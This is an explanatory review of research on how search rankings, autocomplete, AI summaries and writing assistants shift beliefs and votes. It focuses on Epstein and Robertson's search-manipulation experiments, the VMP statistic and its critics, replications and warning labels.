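# Measuring how small AI suggestions shift beliefs and votes across a population

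## What counts as a small nudge, and how a shift in opinion is measured

People now find, read and write much of their political material through software that makes small suggestions. A search engine lists some pages above others, an email program offers the end of a half-typed sentence, and a video site cues up the next clip. Since about 2013, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether such features change what people believe and how they vote. The effect on any one person may be slight, but so many people use the same few products that a slight push in one direction could decide a close election. Whether that happens depends on how large the push is, how long it lasts, how many people it reaches, and whether the products favor one side at all. Published results range from almost no effect to shifts of "80%" in some groups, partly because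 researchers designed their studies differently and chose different numbers to report.

### Suggestions that do not look like arguments

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge". *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses it, as they do, for a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour, removes no option, leaves financial incentives roughly the same and is easy to avoid. The standard example is the default, or preselected option. People tend to keep it, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), because that takes no deliberation, while weighing the alternatives takes effort.

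A low-salience suggestion is a close relative of the nudge: an option, ordering or completion that a system offers without presenting it as an argument. The user can see it perfectly well but has no particular reason to treat it as an attempt to persuade. Such suggestions reach people through several channels:

- result order, meaning which pages a search engine puts at the top;
- query suggestions, the completions that appear while someone types into a search box;
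- AI summaries, the machine-written answers on a search results page;
- writing suggestions, the continuations or drafts that a tool offers while someone writes their own text;
- feed order, meaning which posts or videos a platform shows first or next.

A slant can appear without anyone intending it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that a writing assistant that avoids politics must still offer some framing or example ahead of others. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), the presence of an AI summary on a mock search page with varied results was enough to shift attitudes.

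People are also poor judges of whether a suggestion has moved them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) distrusted AI summaries and ranked them below user reviews, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". A writing tool makes some views easier to express, much as an ordinary nudge makes some choices more convenient.

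A chatbot that openly argues a case differs from a small nudge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to persuade people to adopt a policy stance, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes and contained about 37 checkable claims each. We can infer little about the effect of an autocomplete menu from the size of that effect, though researchers measure both in much the same way.

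### The basic experiment

People who read slanted sources often held slanted views beforehand, so comparing readers with non-readers shows little about the source's effect. Researchers therefore assign participants to groups at random. Differences between the groups' answers then reflect the treatment plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* has a typical design. Participants said whether and how they would vote in an upcoming special election, scrolled through a simulated Facebook, and then answered the same questions again. One randomly chosen group received the manipulation, and the other served as the control. Some people change their answers even without the manipulation, so researchers use the control group to measure how many do.

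What the control group does affects what the result means. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so both groups spent time talking to a machine. Jakesch and colleagues gave theirs no writing assistant, so a difference from the control group could reflect having an assistant as well as the assistant's slant. They therefore tested two slanted assistants, one favourable to social media and one critical of it. Opinions moved in opposite directions, which the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain. The size of the measured effect also depends on which groups a study compares, because the gap between two opposite slants will be roughly twice the gap between one slant and neutral.

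The "before" question makes estimates more precise, since earlier opinions predict later ones. But people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it, so Jakesch and colleagues left the question out and relied on random assignment alone.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to match. This bias, called a demand effect, is a natural concern in a study that asks for someone's opinion of two candidates, shows them search results favouring one, and asks again. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) reran five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some participants, chosen at random, the hypothesis. This did not change the results. When they also paid people to answer as the hypothesis predicted, the results sometimes differed, but they could detect no average difference across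 the experiments. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

That is reassuring, but participants may guess a study's purpose more easily when they answer the same question before and after using a mock search engine than when they take an ordinary survey, so precautions still matter. Jakesch and colleagues put some distance between the writing task and the main opinion question, and asked participants what they thought the study was about; only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. A follow-up months later is another check, since someone who changed their answer only to please a researcher has little reason to stick to it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to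 10 months, but politeness does not easily explain the small effect that remained.

Researchers can also mislead themselves, because the same data can be analyzed in many ways. The usual remedy is preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and file the plan in a time-stamped public repository, as VU Amsterdam's *Preregistration* describes. Outsiders can then see what changed later.

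An experiment on Facebook shows why it matters to file an analysis plan in advance. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested election-day reminders to vote in 2012 and checked turnout against public records. A simple comparison showed that turnout rose by 0.17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from −0.05 to 0.4, which includes zero. When they adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate became 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, which excludes zero. Both analyses are reasonable, and the researchers reported both. Another team could have reported only the second, and without a plan on file readers would not know.

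Selective publication has damaged the wider literature on nudges. One large meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, judged nudges effective. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected it for the tendency of positive results to be published and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data far less favourably than the original team had. Both papers assess an average over very different nudges, so a particular one, such as result order, may still work reliably. But they are a good reason to trust preregistered studies and replications over a striking first result.

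### One result, four numbers

Suppose 100 people use a search engine whose results favour candidate A. Beforehand, 50 prefer A and 50 prefer B. Afterwards, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, while a control group stays at 50–50. A researcher can report this shift in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point shift | 60% − 50% | 10 points |
| Relative increase | (60 − 50) / 50 | 20% |
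| Change in margin (A's lead over B) | (60 − 40) − (50 − 50) | 20 points |
| Standardised effect (d) | 0.10 / 0.495 | 0.20 |

The standardised effect, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Researchers use it to compare studies that used different scales. By convention, a d of 0.2 is "small". If a preference for A is scored as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the standard deviation here is about 0.495, so a d of 0.2 is a gain of about 10 percentage points for a candidate.

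The relative increase is the easiest measure to misread. The psychologist Robert Epstein, whose group ran the original search ranking experiments, calls it vote manipulation power, or VMP. Its formula is (x' − x)/x, where x is the number of people who favoured the candidate before the search and x' the number afterwards. Epstein and Flores (2024) note in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* that VMP equals the change in margin if people start evenly divided, as it does in the table. From any other start, the two differ. Their experiments with biased sequences of videos produced shifts in voting preference of 51.5% to 65.6%. From an even split, 51.5% means that the candidate's share rises by about 26 points, which is still a very large effect but half of what a casual reader would take from the figure.

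A relative increase cannot be converted to percentage points without the starting share. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites shifts of "as much as 80%" in some demographic groups. An 80% increase could be a rise from 10 people in 100 to 18, which is 8 points, or from 50 to 90, which is 40 points. Relative figures for the difference between two treatments also depend on the starting value. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with one AI model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, a difference of 2.94 points.

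The term "percentage points" can also mislead. In the chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the reported points are points on that scale. An average rise of 10 does not mean that 10 people in 100 switched sides, because everyone could have become slightly more favourable without anyone switching.

Some papers report odds ratios instead: the odds of choosing an option in one group divided by the odds in another. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, helpfully give one result both ways. Telling a chatbot to argue a side, compared with letting it talk naturally, had an odds ratio of 3.36, which sounds like a tripling. The same effect was 10.6 percentage points. (No fixed rule links the two figures, since this odds ratio comes from a statistical model that also takes account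 of each person's party and ideology.)

### Clicks, opinions and votes

A study may record what people click or write, what they say they believe, or how they vote. These can differ widely, yet researchers often measure the easiest one and then discuss the one that matters most.

Jakesch and colleagues measured both writing and belief. The slanted assistant shifted the views in participants' posts by d = 0.5 and the opinions they reported in a later survey by about 0.2. In that survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media called it good for society, against 35% of the control group. Some of the difference between the two effects is unsurprising, because the assistant wrote part of the text and accepting a sentence is quicker than composing one. Measuring the change in opinion from the posts alone would have given an estimate more than twice as large.

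Stated opinion is also an uncertain guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, and signing rose by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that most increased stated support were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions, and 0.18 across 8 versions in the second experiment. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

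Voting is even harder to observe. When Facebook offered users an "I Voted" button in 2010, Bond et al. (2012), in *A 61 million person experiment in social influence political mobilization*, treated a click as self-expression, since people may click to be seen as voters. They used public records to check who had actually voted. Those records cover only turnout. Because ballots are secret, experiments on individual vote choice have to rely on what participants say. Effects on verified behaviour can be tiny. Jones and colleagues needed about 15 million matched voter records to detect the 0.24-point effect they found.

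### What a system could do and what it is doing

Most experiments in this field measure capacity, which is how far a system could influence people if someone tilted it. Jakesch and colleagues say they used a model that strongly favoured one view to explore its potential to shift opinions. Actual influence also requires a tilt in the deployed product, measured against a stated neutral baseline, and reach, which is the share of the population that sees the suggestion on the issue.

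Claims about elections often do not account for this difference. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objected that the researchers behind an early search experiment in India assumed the same effect on every undecided voter, when many voters do not use search engines to research candidates. Epstein and Flores cite a YouTube official's statement that the site's own suggestions account for 70% of viewing time. That is evidence of the suggestions' general reach, but not of how much of the viewing concerns candidates or whether the suggestions favour any of them.

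Even a chatbot with a measured political lean may have no detectable effect on opinion. For each of four policy topics, Aldahoul and colleagues picked the chatbots whose answers leaned furthest left and furthest right, then had people in the United States discuss a proposal with one of them for three minutes. When the researchers told the chatbots only to stay on topic and behave naturally, opinion moved by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opinion moved by more than 10 points only when they told the chatbots to argue a side.

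The confidence interval around this null result extends up to a shift of a little over one point, converted at the same rate as the study's other figures, and some elections are decided by less. The result also comes from a single short conversation, while people use the same assistants repeatedly. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts might build up over many conversations, which an experiment with one session cannot detect.

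## Search rankings: the original experiments and the size of the effect

Much of the concern about small suggestions and elections goes back to Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015). They described five experiments with 4,556 people and concluded that biased search rankings could shift undecided voters "by 20% or more". Epstein reprinted the paper with its vote counts in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, so anyone can recalculate the result. The rankings shifted people's answers by an average of about 19 percentage points when Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew, and by under 4 points when Indians chose among the main candidates in their own election.

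### A search engine with adjustable rankings

Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which looked and worked much like Google but let them choose the order of the results. For the American experiments, they collected 30 real search results about Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott, along with copies of the linked pages. Three independent observers rated how strongly each page favoured either candidate. The researchers used these ratings to make three lists. The first ran from the most pro-Gillard page to the most pro-Abbott page, the second reversed that order, and the third was a neutral list that alternated between the two sides.

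Participants read short biographies of both candidates, rated each candidate, and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the three lists. Participants had up to 15 minutes to look through five pages of six results each, and could open any result and stop when they had seen enough. Afterwards they answered the same questions. In the laboratory sessions, the supervising assistants knew neither the hypothesis nor which group each participant was in.

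Everybody had access to the same 30 pages, but few can have read them all. People in the online version searched for about five minutes on average and clicked mostly on the top results, as people do on real search engines, so someone with the pro-Gillard list read mainly pro-Gillard material. Reordering the results therefore changed both the position of each page and the mix of pages people read, and the experiments measure the combined effect.

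The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people each. The researchers recruited them through newspaper and online advertisements and notices in senior recreation centres, and paid them $25 each. The first experiment used the fully one-sided lists. In the second, the researchers disguised the slant by swapping the results in positions 4 and 27, which put one result favouring the other candidate among the six on the first page. In the third, they swapped positions 3 and 28 instead, so that this result was higher up, where more people would look at it. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 states. The researchers recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 each. The fifth took place in India.

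### From 701 votes to 961

Epstein and Robertson report their results as VMP, the relative increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate. They calculate it by pooling the groups that saw slanted lists and leaving out the neutral group. In the online experiment, 317 of the 700 people shown the pro-Gillard list preferred Gillard before the search, and 384 of the 700 shown the pro-Abbott list preferred Abbott, for a total of 701 (x). After the search, the numbers were 489 and 472, for a total of 961 (x').

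VMP = (961 − 701) / 701 = 37.1%

Percentage-point shift = (961 − 701) / 1,400 = 18.6 points

The same calculation works for all five experiments.

| Experiment | People with slanted rankings | Chose the favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Percentage-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2 | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego 3 | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
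| US online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

In the American experiments, about half the participants already preferred the candidate their list favoured, so VMP is roughly double the percentage-point shift. In India, where there were three candidates, about a third did, so VMP is roughly triple the shift.

The San Diego figures are the least reliable. Each slanted group had only 34 people, and in the first experiment 14 of the 15 votes gained came from a single group, which started with only 8 Gillard supporters. A group that starts that far from an even split by chance will tend to move back towards it whatever its members read. Epstein and Robertson warned that samples this small might have exaggerated the effect. The online experiment is much better evidence. When they reweighted it to match the US population by age, sex, race and education,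 the VMP was 36.7% by one method and 33.5% by another, so the makeup of the sample explains little of the result.

A shift of 18.6 points is large for about five minutes of reading, but these participants had almost no other information. They rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Voters in a real campaign

Epstein and Robertson chose an Australian election so that their American participants would have no prior loyalties. They acknowledged that voters in a real election know the candidates and hear from the campaigns every day, and that either of these might "minimize or negate the influence of biased search rankings". So in 2014 they recruited English-speaking Indians who described themselves as undecided and had not yet voted in that spring's parliamentary election. These participants rated their familiarity with the three main candidates, Rahul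 Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10.

Each person saw rankings that favoured one of the three candidates. This time there was no neutral list, so people whose rankings favoured Modi, for example, can be compared only with people whose rankings favoured one of his rivals. The published counts allow that comparison.

| Candidate | Votes when rankings favoured the candidate | Relative increase | Shift in points | Shift when rankings favoured a rival |
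|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 115 → 144 of 709 | 25.2% | +4.1 | −0.6 |
| Kejriwal | 183 → 199 of 688 | 8.7% | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| Modi | 430 → 462 of 753 | 7.4% | +4.2 | −2.4 |

All three candidates gained when the rankings favoured them and slipped when the rankings favoured someone else, which is good evidence of a real effect even without a neutral group. But the effect was small. On a scale from −5 to +5, people's stated likelihood of voting for the favoured candidate rose by 0.16 to 0.33 points. Overall impressions of Gandhi fell slightly even among people whose rankings favoured him, although they fell further in the other two groups.

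The table also shows the problem with relative increases. Gandhi and Modi each gained about 4 percentage points of the vote, but Gandhi's relative increase is more than three times Modi's because he began with far fewer supporters.

Familiarity with the candidates is the obvious explanation for the drop from 18.6 points to 3.6. The online American experiment offers some support, since participants who said they knew the candidates fairly well had a VMP of 19.3%, half that of the rest. But the Indian experiment also differed in its search pages, number of candidates and political setting. The researchers had arranged the rankings with what they called a limited understanding of Indian politics, and partway through they hired a local consultant and made slight changes. VMP was 9.5% before the changes and 12.3% after, which they take as a sign that better rankings would have had a larger effect.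 They may be right, but the two confidence intervals overlap heavily, and people who took part later in the campaign may have differed in other ways.

### What VMP measures: Zweig's critique

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that the published results are strongly exaggerated because VMP adds together the effects of favouring each candidate. In the online experiment, Gillard gained 24.6 points in the group whose list favoured her, and Abbott gained 12.6 in his. Their sum is about equal to the VMP of 37.1. Anyone using a search engine to tip an election would favour only one candidate, and so could not get both gains.

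She is right that VMP is not the share of voters a search engine could sway. The paper defines VMP correctly when presenting the results, but encourages the mistake by later describing it as "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed". That description would put the share at 37% in the online experiment, where the net movement towards the favoured candidate was under 19% of participants.

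However, VMP is less arbitrary than Zweig suggests, at least when two candidates start level. In that case it is close to the net share of the rival's supporters who changed sides, a kind of measure she calls sensible. In the online experiment, 699 people began by preferring the candidate their list did not favour, and the net gain of 260 is 37.2% of them. VMP is also close to the change in the favoured candidate's lead. Her objection to the paper's use of VMP in its formula for the winning margin that rankings could overcome is therefore overstated.

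Neither of these readings carries over to India's three-way race. There, 1,422 people began by preferring someone other than the favoured candidate, and the net gain of 77 is 5.4% of them, about half the VMP. Zweig puts the Indian effect at 2 to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate, and the vote counts bear her out. (Her average of 3% is a little low because she rounded the three figures before averaging them. The unrounded average is 3.6%.)

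Zweig also shows that VMP can exceed 100%. In her example, the favoured candidate rises from 200 votes to 420 in each of three groups of 600. This gives a VMP of 110%, while the candidate's share of the vote rises by 37 percentage points. VMP can exceed 100% because it is a relative increase, and any relative increase can do so when the starting share is below half. Zweig attributes this partly to counting wavering voters more than once, but each participant belonged to one group and appears once in the total.

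Zweig also complains that VMP ignores the neutral group. In the 2015 counts, that group moved 6.3 points towards Gillard in the online experiment and 8 votes out of 34 in the second San Diego experiment, although Epstein wrote in his Senate testimony that preferences in such groups typically shift "very little or not at all". Zweig infers that Gillard may simply have looked like the better candidate once people read about her.

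Correcting for this drift leaves the average effect at 18.6 points. If Gillard would have gained 6.3 points anyway and Abbott would have lost 6.3, the list favouring Gillard added 18.3 points to her support and the list favouring Abbott added 18.9 to his. The average stays the same because a general drift towards one candidate inflates one group's shift and shrinks the other's by the same amount. The correction also removes most of the apparent difference between the two candidates, which Zweig had taken as a sign that the effect depends strongly on whom the rankings favour.

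### Where the 20% comes from

The Indian result changed before it was published. Just after the election, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that rankings could push votes towards a candidate "by about 12 per cent". Brookings described the same result as voters being about 12% *more likely* to favour the candidate, so the figure is relative. NDTV also reported that the experiment had shifted the preferences of 19% of women over 35. If that figure is a VMP, as the others were, the share of women whose preferences changed was much smaller.

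The published VMP for India was 10.6%, well under the "20% or more" in the paper's summary. It reaches 19.8% only after Epstein and Robertson remove 56 people (2.6% of the sample) with "oppositional responses", who preferred the candidate favoured by the rankings before the search and someone else afterwards. Removing them lowers the number who preferred the favoured candidate before the search from 728 to 672 but leaves the number afterwards at 805, and (805 − 672)/672 is 19.8%.

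These figures also imply that 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away. That split is too lopsided to be chance, and it gives the 3.6-point shift a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.3 to 4.8 points. But deleting the 56 means selecting participants by their outcome, which can produce an effect where none exists. If the rankings had no influence and 56 people drifted each way because they were undecided, the true VMP would be zero, but deleting those who drifted away would raise it to 8.3%.

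Epstein and Robertson reasoned that a search engine company could predict which voters would react against a slanted list and would not show it to them. They acknowledge that the higher figure assumes advance knowledge of who those voters are. They identified the 56 only afterward, from their final answers, and some of these people may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the order of the results. The paper takes the same step with the people who took part after the consultant's changes, which raises their VMP from 12.3% to 24.5%.

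The American experiments all exceed 20% without any such adjustment, so the summary is accurate for VMP among people choosing between candidates they don't know. For real elections, 20% is the paper's forecast of what "optimized, targeted rankings" could achieve. Epstein's testimony eight years later describes a shift of 20% or more as the "typical" finding and does not mention that the 2015 experiment on an election in progress found about half that.

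### Where the 80% comes from

The other famous number, a VMP of 80.0%, comes from one subgroup in the American online experiment, moderate Republicans. Zweig attributes it to the Indian study, but the highest figure there was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala.

Both figures rest on very few people. The paper lists only subgroups with at least 50 members, but VMP is a percentage of the smaller number who already preferred the favoured candidate. The 95% confidence interval for moderate Republicans runs from 62.5% to 97.5%. The formula that reproduces the paper's interval for the whole online sample gives an interval that wide when the starting number is about 20. The 80% figure therefore appears to describe a rise from 20 supporters to 36, which is a shift of about 40 percentage points if the group started evenly split. Among the men from Kerala, the number of supporters appears to have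 risen from 11 to 19.

Epstein and Robertson grouped participants by party, ideology, income, state, sex, age and other traits, and by combinations of these, then listed the ten most and ten least susceptible groups in each country. They did not report how many groups they checked, and they called the groups "somewhat arbitrary, overlapping, and by no means definitive". Zweig compares the procedure to throwing a die until an unlikely run of sixes turns up. The highest of many noisy estimates has usually been inflated by chance.

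Some groups may well be more susceptible than others, but the patterns have not been consistent across experiments. Conservative women were among the ten most susceptible groups in the United States, with a VMP of 54.7%. In India they ranked last, with a VMP of −11.8%, meaning they moved, on balance, away from the favoured candidate. Republicans in the 2015 American experiment were more susceptible than Democrats, 54.4% to 37.7%. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) exposed Americans to slanted material on simulated versions of Google, Alexa and Twitter in turn, and the VMP was 62.0% for liberals and 35.3% for conservatives. The materials and candidates differed, so these results do not strictly contradict each other, but they are a poor basis for identifying which voters a search engine could target.

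Later accounts often gave less detail about the subgroup behind the 80% figure. Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas* reported that rankings could shift preferences "by 20% to 80% depending on demographics", although the 2015 paper's American subgroups went as low as 15% and several Indian subgroups were below zero. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023), in *What would happen if Twitter sent consequential messages*, cite the paper for shifts of "as much as 80%" among undecided voters and do not mention a subgroup. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* keeps the words "in some demographic groups" but does not mention that the figure rests on a starting count of about 20 people.

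### An artificial task

In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung reported that all 60 comparisons of how people rated the candidates across Epstein and Robertson's five experiments went in the predicted direction. The statisticians had expected to find a few lucky results picked out of noisy data. Their doubts were about what such a consistent result means for an election.

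Participants may have changed their answers because they assumed the second answer was supposed to reflect the reading, which is known as a demand effect. Slanting the lists in both directions does not remove this problem, because each group could infer a different expected answer from what it had just read. The Indian result limits how much demand effects can explain, since most of those participants did not give the expected answer, though they could have done so as easily as the Americans. But people may give the expected answer only when they have no view of their own, in which case the American figure would still be inflated.

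Gelman and Fung also objected that the rankings were far more slanted than anything in a real search. Someone using the fully one-sided list had to reach the fourth or fifth page of results to find anything strongly in favour of the other candidate. The later lists were only a little milder, with one opposing web page moved into the top six to disguise the bias.

Participants answered the final questions as soon as they stopped searching, while real voters may search weeks before an election. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that they could not rule out "only a transient effect", and noted that attitude changes in the laboratory sometimes last only hours. They speculated that repeated searches over weeks or months would make the new preferences stable and stronger. In an article for Politico, however, Epstein wrote that the effect of repeated exposure "would undoubtedly be larger". Gelman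 and Fung pointed out that nothing in the experiments supports that degree of confidence.

In the 2025 experiment by Epstein and colleagues, participants used three slanted platforms one after another and answered questions straight after each. VMP rose from 42.4% after the first platform to 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. This shows that the effects of slanted material can add up within a short period, but not whether any of the shift lasts. The candidates were again Australian, and the researchers excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with either one above 3 out of 10.

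### Whether people noticed

The claim that this influence is invisible depends on how the researchers measured awareness. After the search, they asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them and gave them a box for comments. They counted participants as aware only if they answered yes and wrote a phrase from a set list, such as "biased", "skewed" or "pro Modi". By this standard, 75% of participants who saw slanted rankings in the first San Diego experiment showed no awareness. The figure was 85% in the second, 100% in the third, 91.4% online and 99.5% in India.

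The question was deliberately vague because asking people directly whether the results seemed biased might have put the idea into their heads. But a person can notice that every result praises the same candidate without being bothered by it, or can object in words that are not on the list. Epstein and Robertson called the method a weakness and wrote that they "probably underestimated the number of detections". The 99.5% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share who noticed nothing. Epstein's testimony repeats the figure without that caveat.

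The testimony also repeats a more surprising claim, that people who detect the bias shift even further towards the favoured candidate. In the online experiment the VMP was 45.0% for the 120 people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3% for the other 1,280. The confidence interval for the smaller group runs from 32.4% to 57.6%, which easily includes the figure for everyone else. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and those who noticed may have read more of the results and so taken in more of the slanted material. The evidence is good enough to conclude that noticing the bias did not make people immune to it, but not that it made them more susceptible. In India the comparison depends on ten people.

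## Does the ranking effect replicate, and what causes it

Robert Epstein's group has repeated its ranking experiment several times and found large shifts each time. Other teams have found smaller shifts or none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in design, and the best-known null result is weaker evidence than it appears to be. The effect most likely arises because people mostly click the top results, so a slanted order changes what they read.

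### Repeats by the original team

Shortly before Britain's 2015 general election, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with David Cameron and Ed Miliband instead of the two Australian politicians (*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, 2017). Almost everything else stayed the same, including the mock search engine and the recruitment through Mechanical Turk. Of the participants, 86% lived in the United States. The lists of results were slightly more one-sided than in the 2015 online experiment because the researchers no longer disguised the slant by putting a result favouring the other candidate on the first page.

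Of the 800 people who saw slanted rankings without any warning, 182 switched to the favoured candidate and 29 switched away, a net shift of 19.1 percentage points, compared with 18.6 in 2015. The relative increases (VMP) were 39.0% and 37.1%. Miliband gained 23.8 points from rankings in his favour, and Cameron gained 14.5. This difference puzzled the researchers, but most of it disappears after allowing for the neutral group's 3.3-point drift towards Miliband.

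In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and a new co-author, Ji Li, then tried topics other than elections. They published the paper in 2024 but collected the data in March 2016. The 1,137 participants had all said they held no strong beliefs about their topic. The method was otherwise the same.

| Topic | Chose the favoured view, before → after | Relative increase | Percentage-point shift |
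|---|---|---|---|
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | about 15 |
| Are people born gay, or do they choose to be? | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The shift was smallest on sexual orientation, the topic people knew best. They rated their familiarity with the arguments about it at 7.3 out of 10, compared with about 3 to 4 for the other two topics. That fits the earlier contrast between Americans judging foreign politicians and Indians judging their own, although three topics are too few to establish a pattern.

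In the first experiment, 38% of participants could tell that the results were slanted, as could 50% in the second and 29% in the third. Yet Epstein and Li conclude that search results will almost always shift people's thinking without their awareness.

The group obtained a similar result as a by-product of another study, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, in which the VMP was 44.1% among 208 people who saw slanted results with nothing added to the page.

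These experiments are good evidence that the result is reliable under the original conditions. But they share a lead author, a procedure and a type of participant, so any flaw in the first study, including its openness to demand effects, probably affects the rest. No participant in the British or issue experiments was choosing among candidates in a campaign they had lived through, so these studies don't help explain why the shift in India was so much smaller.

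Epstein and Li also cite 15 works as partial or full replications. Eight of them are by Epstein and his co-workers, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. Another of the 15 is the best-known null result, discussed below.

### Warnings and alternating results

The 2017 study also tested whether warnings reduce the effect. One group saw a banner saying that the results were biased towards a named candidate. Another saw the same banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate it favoured. The banner cut the shift from 19.1 points to 11.0 (a VMP of 22.1%), and the banner with labels cut it to 6.5 (13.8%).

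The labels seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. Each slanted list switched from one candidate to the other at the 16th result. People who saw the labels spent much more time on that result and clicked on it more often. People who searched further down the list generally shifted less. Some participants may also have pushed back against the slant, since 50 people who saw labels switched away from the favoured candidate, compared with 29 who saw no warning. Or they may have worked out that a sensible person should not be swayed by results marked as biased.

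These warnings were specific and accurate because four people had already rated every page, an advantage that real warnings would lack. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would judge live results automatically, but they did not build one. They also describe an experiment by Ludolph and co-workers on vaccine searches, in which a general warning about misleading information did little unless it came with clear factual information. Warnings have also failed in experiments with AI writing tools.

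The alternating list reduced the effect most, and the researchers conclude that only something like an equal-time rule eliminates it completely. That is nearly true by definition, because the people who saw alternating results were the control group, and a list that favours neither candidate has no favoured candidate to help. Balanced results still change minds, though. Without warnings, 91 of the control group's 400 members switched candidates, but 52 went one way and 39 the other.

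An equal-time rule would also be hard to apply beyond two-candidate races. Epstein and Li themselves write that applying it generally would make search results worthless, and suggest using it for political candidates at most. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, warn that balancing viewpoints can amplify hate and misinformation. For a question such as vaccine safety, strict alternation would give half of the top results to the side with weaker evidence.

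The 2017 data strengthen one claim that looked weak in the original study, which is that people who notice the bias move even further towards the favoured candidate. Among participants who saw no warning, VMP was 67.9% for those who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% for the rest, and this time the difference was statistically significant. It largely disappeared among people who saw warnings. The 67.9% figure appears to describe a rise from 28 people to 47. The people who noticed the bias also clicked more on lower-ranked results, so awareness itself may not be the cause of the larger shift.

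### The null result from Delft

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study that failed to find a ranking effect. The researchers, based mainly at Delft University of Technology, analyzed answers from 364 people who held mild views on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw ten search results, five on each side, and only the order varied. The two sides were mixed together in the "little bias" condition, all five results on one side came first in the "extreme bias" condition, and "moderate bias" fell in between. Half the lists favoured the supporting side and half the opposing side. Participants rated their view on a seven-point scale before and after spending at least two minutes with the results.

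Attitudes changed by about the same amount in all three conditions (F = 1.67, p = 0.19). A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Draws and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. It was 8.56, meaning the data were about 8.5 times as likely if the order had no influence as if it had some.

However, this test could hardly have detected a ranking effect. It used absolute change, which counts a one-point move in favour of zoos the same as a one-point move against them. Suppose someone would move one point against zoos after reading a mixed list, but one point in favour after a list with the pro-zoo pages on top. The ranking has reversed the effect of the search, yet the absolute change is 1 in both cases.

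The researchers originally planned to use the raw change. They switched to absolute change because half the lists favoured each side, so movements in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Absolute change doesn't solve that problem. The natural solution is to count movement towards the favoured side as positive and movement away from it as negative, as Epstein's group does.

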